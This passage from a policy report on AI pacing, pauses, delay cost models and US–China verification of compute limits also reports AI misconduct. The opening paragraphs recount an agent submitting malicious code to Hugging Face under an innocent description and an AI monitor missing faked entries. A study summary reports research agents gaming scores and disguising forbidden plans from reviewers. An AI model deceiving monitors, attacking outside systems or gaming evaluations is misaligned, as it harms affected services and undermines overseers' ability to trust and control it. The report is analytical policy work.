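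AI monitors did less well. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and it missed some of the faked entries. It also described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. People had to catch such mistakes, and no team of people could have read all the transcripts in the time available.

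### Using AI to do the safety research

A short delay could achieve much more if AI did most of the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI researchers could reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

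For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

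They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a test:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. With two tests, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. Closing 50% on one and nothing on the other gives zero, so the agents had to make progress on every test.

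For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150.

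A more realistic trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on Anthropic's automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the company's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit score, so the gap in everyday behaviour may be larger.

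Researchers already know how to measure all these faults. None of the tests resembles a thousand agents planning an attack over several days, and such failures take long, expensive runs to observe. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment research will speed up less than capability research. They also didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of it involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in a few cases it was an attempt to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

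*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated researchers might produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then go ahead with false confidence, which could be worse than finding no solution. Such errors are most likely on questions that people can't easily check, and those questions are also behind Yudkowsky and Soares' belief that alignment can't succeed in time. Chen and colleagues' results give good reason to think that months of extra work would reduce known faults, but they are little help in estimating the effect on unknown ones.

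### Waiting until there is a real system to study

Extra time may also be more useful at some stages than at others. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it and use it to help with the research. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for some weeks or months, then quickly for about a year, and more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He assumes these rates of progress rather than measuring them.

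A pause also gives time for tests, and Bostrom models their value. In his model, a system with a risk *r* of causing catastrophe fails each test with probability *r*. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, so a few tests are usually enough to detect a very dangerous system. Tests are much less useful for telling similar risks apart. If developers think a 10% risk and a 20% risk are equally likely, one passed test raises the probability of the lower risk only from 50% to 53%. The best policy is to base the length of the wait on the test results, which requires leaders who are willing to act on a failed test.

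The Hugging Face attack is a serious problem for the plan to hurry first and pause later. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it happened during a safety evaluation. A pause before deployment would not have prevented it. Developers who want to study AGI before they deploy it will need far better containment than OpenAI had in July, and they will have to build that containment before the AGI exists.

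### Compute stored up during a pause

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. For instance, if governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later when it would help. He also warns about a compute overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold off on using them. When the pause ends, AI could leap ahead without giving people a chance to learn from the models in between.

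Earlier trends roughly indicate how large the leap could be. If the leading AI supercomputers kept growing about 2.5-fold a year during a pause, and algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, a developer could train with the equivalent of about 7.5 times as much compute after a one-year pause and 57 times as much after two years.

This estimate is probably too high. Companies that couldn't train large models would buy fewer chips, and algorithms would improve more slowly because researchers discover better ones partly through large experiments. The size of the leap also depends on what the pause covers. The most compute would build up under a cap on training runs alone. Less would build up under MIRI's draft treaty, which would also restrict chips and research. Pacing also leads to much less buildup, because companies keep training new models. Governments could also end a moratorium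 by raising the limit in small steps, provided they could still enforce it. The overhang is therefore a weak argument against pausing in general, though it is a good reason to design a pause carefully.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom puts the ordinary death toll at 170,000 people a day and argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a risky operation and a disease that will eventually kill him.

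In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

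The 97% threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, judged by average life expectancy, but few people propose waiting forever. In Bostrom's model, if the decision-maker can wait while safety improves, the best delay is longer when the risk is higher, but usually less than ten years. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and slow progress makes it nearly useless.

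In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration while ignoring the assumptions behind it. That paper counts only people alive now. In what appears to be his reply, Bostrom says this moral standpoint may be part of a more plausible view, but he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He adds that the paper, which considers what an ideal planner would do, doesn't imply any particular policy.

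### A year's delay in numbers

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%, die each year. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end all deaths and a failed one would kill everyone. In a year's delay, 60 million people would then die whom success would have saved. To save as many lives on average, the delay must raise the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points.

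This slightly overstates the cost, because the 60 million would have lived only if an earlier launch had succeeded. If the chance of success is *p* now and a share *d* of people die during the delay, the gain that is needed is

p × d / (1 − d)

With *d* at 0.73%, this is at most 0.74 points. How hard it is to achieve depends on how dangerous superintelligence is to begin with.

| Risk of failure now | Risk at which a year's delay breaks even | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
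|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 3% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 73% |
| 0.5% | Impossible | More than all of it |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept a year's delay if safety researchers can use it to remove a thirtieth of that risk, but someone who puts the risk below 0.7% should refuse the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Much of the disagreement between accelerators and supporters of pacing is therefore about the size of the risk, so they could want opposite policies even if they agreed on every moral question.

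A longer delay also has to raise the chance of success by more to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining its next model postponed success by as long, it would need to raise the chance by less than 0.1 percentage points. At today's death rate, roughly 1.2 billion people would die during the twenty-year ban in *A Narrow Path*. If the chance of success is 80% now, it would have to reach about 94% by the end of the ban. If the chance is nearly zero now, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, there is almost nothing to lose by waiting.

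This calculation depends on strong assumptions. If success prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would need to raise the chance of success by only about half as much to be worthwhile. If failure killed fewer people, the delay would need to raise it by more. The calculation also assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the year and that a delay in one country delays superintelligence everywhere. If a careless rival uses the year to catch up, the chance of success could fall.

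### Age, discounting and future generations

The calculation treats every death as an equal loss, but most people who die in a given year are old. Their age makes no difference if superintelligence would restore everyone's youth, since an 80-year-old who died before then would lose as many centuries as a child. If it would only lengthen lives somewhat, the old have less to gain. Suppose each person who dies during the delay misses 20 extra years, while each person killed by a failure loses 40. The gain needed to justify a year's delay then falls by half.

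How much delay is in a person's own interest also depends on their age. Bostrom puts a healthy young adult's chance of dying in a given year at 0.05 to 0.08%. If the risk of failure is 20%, such a person should accept a year's delay if it raises the chance of success by about 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year would need a rise of about 9 points. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay. The opposite follows if a life is complete at about seventy, because the young then have the most to lose. He rejects this view because he thinks people value extra years less in old age mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

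Many people also care less about benefits in the distant future. Suppose they discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, have a yearly chance *m* of dying, and expect life after success to be *q* times as good as life now. A year's delay then breaks even if it raises the chance of success by about

(m + ρ)p − ρ/q

The first part is the loss from dying before success or having to wait for it. The second is the value of living another ordinary year before taking the risk. With a 3% discount rate and an 80% chance of success, the two parts cancel if life afterwards is longer but no better, so a year's delay is worthwhile even if it barely improves safety. If life afterwards is twice as good, the delay must raise the chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points. Bostrom finds the same reversal, in which discounting favours patience unless the future looks much better than the present.

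Counting future generations changes the result most. If extinction would also prevent the lives of 100 times as many people as are alive today, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.007. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets this subject aside, as Bostrom acknowledges in his introduction to the forum version, but he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce the risk of extinction.

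Waiting can also endanger future generations, because a war or an engineered virus might destroy humanity before superintelligence could help prevent it. If such dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a year's delay must raise the chance of success by nearly 0.1 percentage points to compensate. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a few percent of AI risk could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that leaders who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk than that, so better safety methods might tempt them to launch too early.

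### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones analyses the same trade-off in terms of income. His 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises, includes an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Waiting doesn't make this AI any safer, so a planner decides only how long to run it.

In a simplified version, consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and the yearly risk is δ. One more year makes people richer but puts everything they have at risk. The planner should stop when

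u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, and u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. The left side is therefore the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and it rises as people get richer.

A small change in how much people value extra wealth can turn a reckless policy into a fairly cautious one. Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. If doubling income halves the value of an extra dollar, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If doubling income cuts that value to a quarter, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%.

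The planner in Jones's model tolerates much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because people can tire of extra goods more easily than of extra years of life. The case for hurrying is therefore much stronger if it rests on curing disease rather than on growth. Someone who expects AI mainly to make rich countries richer has little reason to accept even a small chance of extinction.

### A limit on which risks are allowed

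In all of these calculations, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. In RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Beba Cibralic proposes a rule meant to prevent this. Leaders would first reject any strategy that exceeds a limit on catastrophic and irreversible risk, then weigh national interests among the strategies that remain. Under this rule, a president couldn't defend a strategy with a 10% risk of extinction by pointing to the Americans it might cure or the lead over China it might protect.

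The rule suits a decision in which most of the people exposed to the risk have no say. Unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, these people have not consented to the risk, and no government can consent on behalf of the whole world.

The rule is harder to apply if every strategy is dangerous. A long ban might leave people exposed to war and disease, or create a surveillance system that nobody could later remove. If the limit were 1% and no strategy met it, leaders would need another rule, such as choosing the strategy with the lowest risk. Leaders could also pick whichever expert's estimate permitted what they already wanted to do, so the limit would restrain them more if someone else estimated the risk.

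## Can rival states agree on limits, check them and enforce them?

A government that limits the risk from its own AI is still exposed to the risk from its rival's. A limit on both countries would work only if both wanted it, could check each other's compliance and could respond to cheating. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents. Neither has publicly offered to restrict how it trains AI.

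### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first understanding dates from November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). This required little of either country. Both have their own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, so neither would gain much by cheating.

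The US and China began their AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026".

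It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*, gave the date as 27 November and named Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as chairs of the first round. Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting happened. They may have met quietly, but if they did not, missing the first deadline would be a bad start.

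Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the governments must still decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. For instance, a commander could approve a whole operation and leave each strike to a machine.

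The incident channel is also mostly unbuilt. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one trigger for an alert. Both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for alerting each other. In mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without domestic reporting, the channel could easily go unused during another Hugging Face attack, because the government that should send the alert might not know about the attack.

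Rival states might be slow to agree on AI limits, judging by their progress on older dangers. The American and Chinese armed forces have held talks on avoiding accidents at sea since the late 1990s. They are still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, and disagreements within the US administration have slowed the work, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An agreement about training runs would be much harder to write and would require both countries to give up more.

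### What China says it wants

China asks for international rules on AI more readily than the United States does. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help poorer countries build their AI abilities. He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

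Most of these proposals are about who gets AI, and none would cap its capabilities. Open release makes a cap harder to keep. *Global Times* reacted with hostility to Amodei's pacing proposal, which is some evidence of official attitudes, though a newspaper article doesn't establish a government's negotiating position.

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". His statement is consistent with a treaty, but also with building AI as fast as possible and relying on good engineers to keep it under control. Asking Beijing whether it would accept a particular limit if Washington did too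 would be a useful test, but there is no public sign that Washington has asked.

### Who gains from a common limit

Two governments that both feared superintelligence might still want different limits. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead. If both countries accept a cap at the level American models have already reached, the Americans stop and the Chinese catch up nine months later. If both agree to slow down by the same proportion, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. The United States should therefore prefer the slowdown, and China should prefer the cap.

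China might agree to stay behind for a while in exchange for chips, investment or a share in the benefits of American AI. But most American supporters of pacing also want to tighten the chip controls, which would take away one of the best things Washington has to offer.

Many people think the US needs a bigger lead over China before it negotiates limits. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on benchmarks over the past year, yet Americans keep hearing that China is about to catch up. She thinks this anxiety comes largely from mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. If she is right, a bigger lead won't make Washington more willing to negotiate.

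A secret project could be further along than benchmarks show, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. That is a reason for inspections, which would require an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship will allow. He pointed out that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi plan to hold a fourth meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

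### What an inspector could observe

Two surveys cover most of the technical options for checking compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report on their own use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six approaches that don't depend on one another, so a cheater would have to beat several at once. It concludes that states could eventually use them to check rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

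The table draws on both surveys. Its last column is a rough judgement.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power records | Large data centres | Can't tell training from running a chatbot | Usable now |
| Factory inspections, customs and sales records | How many advanced chips exist and who bought them | Misses chips sold before the inspections began | Usable once states grant access |
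| Visits to data centres | The number of chips and how they are connected | Companies fear for their secrets | Usable once states grant access |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | An owner may tamper with it or switch it off | Early products |
| Records of training runs | What declared chips have computed | Says nothing about undeclared chips | Research |
| Monitoring devices on chips and networks | What declared chips are computing now | Must resist tampering by a state | Research |
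| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Intimidation | Usable now, but weakest in closed societies |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres

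A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server that contacted it. This is enough to detect that a chip sold to Malaysia is in Beijing, but not to identify which building it is in or what it is doing there.

Checking what a chip has done is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would take a sample of chips, repeat short stretches of the training and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If a share f of the chips has worked on a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

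1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1%, inspectors need a sample of about 300 chips for a 95% chance of detecting cheating, whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. But chips don't give exactly the same results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to allow small differences without letting a cheater use them to hide violations. The scheme also needs chips that can store such fingerprints securely, and the developer has to let somebody see parts of a very valuable model. A sealed computer that both countries had examined might do the checking without showing either of them the model, but nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a determined intelligence service.

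Limits on compute are still easier to check than the rules Amodei recommends for American companies. To find out whether a Chinese laboratory had waited 60 days before using a new model for research, an inspector would have to see who gave the model which tasks. That would require access like METR's at Anthropic, but inside a foreign company that may also work for the army. A treaty could therefore end up limiting training, because inspectors can count chips, even though automated research may now matter as much.

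### Hidden and distributed training

Larger training runs are easier to detect. MIRI's researchers assume an H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, and a large site uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. A 90-day run would then need the following:

| Size of run (operations) | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 130 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (roughly GPT-4) | about 2,600 | 4 megawatts |
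| 5 × 10²⁶ | about 64,000 | nearly 100 megawatts |

Satellite images would probably reveal the largest of these, but the smallest uses about as much electricity as a supermarket and would fit in an ordinary building. A treaty with a high cap is therefore fairly easy to check from outside, while checking one with a cap of 10²⁴, like MIRI's draft, depends on knowing where the chips are.

A cheater could also spread the work over several places. Training normally needs very fast connections, because the chips exchange results after every step. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that eight groups of chips could each work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing results. The groups communicated 500 times less than in normal training and trained small language models about as well. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters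 on machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

MIRI's draft would not require clusters of up to 16 H100s to be declared. Nine such clusters with 15 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in under three months if distributing the work wasted no computing power. If it wasted half, the cheater would need 18 clusters. Without inspectors at these sites, the project could be detected only through purchase records, network traffic or a leak by an employee. The 5 × 10²⁶ run would need more than 4,000 of these clusters even with no waste, and an operation that large would be hard to keep secret. Distributed training therefore threatens a low cap much more than it threatens a ban on the largest runs.

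A few large hidden sites are the bigger worry for a high cap, because small errors in counting chips could leave enough to supply them. If the world had chips equal to 10 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 1%, gathered in one place, could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 40 times as many as it took to train GPT-4. Records of existing chips are probably less complete than that. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that smuggling would supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and foreign data centres nearly a third. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a count that began at the factories would become more complete every year, which is a reason to start counting before anyone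 has agreed on a limit.

### How better algorithms erode a compute cap

A cap on operations is meant to limit what AI can do, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a cap C allows what used to take a larger amount, R, after

t = ln(R/C) / ln(g) years

Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 20 times a cap of 10²⁴, so the time depends only on g.

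| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁴ operations can match GPT-4's training |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5 years |
| Threefold | 2.7 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 years |
| Sixteenfold | 1.1 years |

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is slightly above their range. The study measured how well models predicted text, so it leaves out much of the later work that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

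Sixteenfold is the low end of an estimate by Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he looked at the least training compute anyone had used to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. He estimated that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. His figure includes the later stages of training, and probably some gains that followers make by training on a stronger model's answers. Under a treaty, those gains would stop once followers had caught up with the best model it allowed.

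A cap may also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the gain since 2012 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models gained much less. If this holds for new discoveries, developers who can't do large runs will make fewer of them and benefit less from them. There has never been a binding cap, so nobody has measured progress under one, and a prudent treaty would plan for anything from two-fold to sixteen-fold.

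The obvious remedy is to lower the cap every year. If progress is threefold a year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds annually, from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in three days. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters that a small company or university department could own, and police far more people for the same protection.

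This is why MIRI's draft and some similar proposals would restrict research as well as chips. If restrictions cut yearly progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap in the example would last more than seven years instead of 2.7. But a better algorithm can start as a few lines of code, which satellites can't detect. The interviews and publication bans in MIRI's draft are also the methods that people in free societies dislike most and that closed states can most easily evade. A cap on compute alone would probably give governments a few years, and they should decide in advance what they want to finish in that time.

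### What could follow a violation

Sanctions work best against countries that need the rest of the world more than it needs them, which is not true of China. On 24 November, China extended a pause on its export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons. A researcher at its Commerce Ministry told The Straits Times that Beijing had "many options" if new American chip rules did too much harm. China could use the same options to respond to sanctions for breaking a treaty, and the United States could also hurt China's economy. The threat of mutual damage might deter both from cheating, but it would also make each reluctant to accuse the other.

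Denying advanced chips is a more precise punishment, but Washington already denies China most of them for competitive reasons, so China would have little left to lose by breaking a treaty. China has shown little interest even in the H200s it may buy, although Bessent thinks China's chip industry is many years behind, according to AsiaOne. Chip denial could enforce a treaty only if China received chips it wanted while it complied. Aschenbrenner and others who want to win would strongly object to that. Denial would still be powerful against countries that can't make advanced chips at all.

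Both of these punishments may also be too slow. A country with 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and repeat GPT-4's training in under three days, or do the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The 2015 nuclear agreement was designed to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to respond. An AI treaty that leaves the chips in place would give much less warning. Limiting the number of chips at each site would give more, as would the slower connections that MIRI's researchers have considered.

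Force is faster, but between nuclear powers it carries the dangers already described for MAIM. It has a mixed record against weaker countries. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, more secret programme.

If the United States or China broke an agreement, the main penalty would be that the other resumed its own development. That threat could be enough to deter violations if they come to light early and a lead of a few months isn't decisive. It fails if a single secret training run could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, because the other side would resume too late to catch up. The chance of enforcing an agreement therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe such an advantage is possible.

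### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

Nuclear arms control began with limits that each side could check from outside the other's territory. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, since instruments in other countries could detect them. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union had set up their hotline only weeks before the ban. The precedent is encouraging for today's incident channel, but the first limits on long-range missiles came nine years later, in 1972, and there may be less time to agree on limits for AI.

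Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and possible to count. But they are much more common in civilian life and don't give off radiation that identifies them. Even nuclear inspections have missed things. International inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. Governments then negotiated wider inspection powers. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concludes that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if states first develop ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets and start a partial system that they can expand quickly.

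Nuclear arms treaties could tolerate some cheating because the superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden ones would have changed little. An AI treaty that aims to prevent superintelligence altogether has no such margin. A pacing agreement has more, because a small violation would put the cheater ahead by weeks rather than let it win outright.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for inspecting private industry. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, under rules that protect trade secrets, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpiles. No member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators found that its government used sarin again in 2017. Russia then protected Syria, its ally, by vetoing the renewal of the investigators'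 mandate. Most armies had also come to see little use for chemical weapons, which can't be said of AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built a huge secret weapons programme. Outsiders suspected this but learned how large it was mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Biology is hard to police because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and the essential material is small and easy to copy. Model weights and algorithms also have both peaceful and dangerous uses, and they are just as easy to copy and hide. A treaty that controlled only these would probably fail in the same way. One that limited chips has a better chance of working, as long as dangerous AI still needs a great many of them.

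## What each strategy asks of the state

A government can keep a promise about chips or training runs only if it controls its own companies, and the strategies differ greatly in how much control they require. A government that wants to accelerate mostly has to leave its companies alone. One that joins a ban has to put inspectors in its data centres and limit what its scientists may publish.

| Strategy | Domestic regulation | Ownership of frontier projects | Open-weight models | Chips and security | Foreign policy |
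|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Few rules; markets and lawsuits correct mistakes | Private | Encourage them | Faster permits for data centres and power stations | Promote American technology and refuse shared limits |
| Win | Whatever protects the lead | Private with state help, or a government project | Keep the strongest models from China | Strict export controls and heavily guarded laboratories | A coalition of democracies that bargains from strength |
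| Deter (MAIM) | Safeguards against misuse | Private, with no bid for dominance | Hold back models that would help terrorists | Track chips, but leave projects open to a rival's sabotage | Threaten sabotage and seek inspections |
| Joint project | Ban frontier training outside the project | Shared by member governments | None at the frontier | Shared control of chips and weights | An alliance that others can join |
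| Defensive technology | Liability rules and early access for defenders | Private, spread among many | Mostly welcome, though they shorten defenders' head start | Secure software, with an emergency switch for large chips | Share defences widely |
| Pace | Tests, embedded evaluators and power to block training or release | Private, under a regulator | Test before release, because nobody can recall them | Export controls and protection against theft | Keep a lead while negotiating common limits |
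| Ban | Forbid large training runs and some research | Nobody may run one | Keep existing models, but allow no stronger ones | Monitored facilities for all large clusters | A treaty with sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

Many authors say little about open-weight models, so several entries in that column are inferred from the rest of their plans. RAND's Freedom of Action has no row because it would pay for preparations that several of these strategies need.

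### Promoter, owner, deterrent, regulator or treaty member

A government can do a lot for AI companies as a customer and promoter. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes three orders that came with the AI Action Plan. One required federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. The others sped up data centre construction and set up a programme to sell American AI abroad. A buying rule needs no new statute, and companies that want federal contracts will train their models to meet it. But it does not constrain a company that can do without those contracts, and a president can use it for political ends as easily as for safety.

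A government that owned the leading project, as Aschenbrenner expects, could slow it down with an order. But it would also be judging its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency, largely because critics thought that promoting nuclear power had made the commission a weaker regulator. An American AGI project would need a separate regulator from the start.

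The deterrence strategy, MAIM, requires the least from legislators, because spies and military hackers would do most of the work in secret. But it conflicts with current law. It is more stable if a rival can get into a country's AI projects, while the EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable models against attack, and California makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased model weights.

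A safety regulator needs staff who can judge a model, a legal standard to judge it by and the power to act on the result. A government that joins a ban needs all of this and must also let in foreign inspectors. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won 56 seats in November, so if every senator voted, a treaty backed by all the Democrats would still need 11 Republican votes.

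### What the law can compel in December 2026

| Law or agreement | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, incident reports and access for evaluation; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Pacing, but mainly at the point of release |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | The information-gathering stage of pacing |
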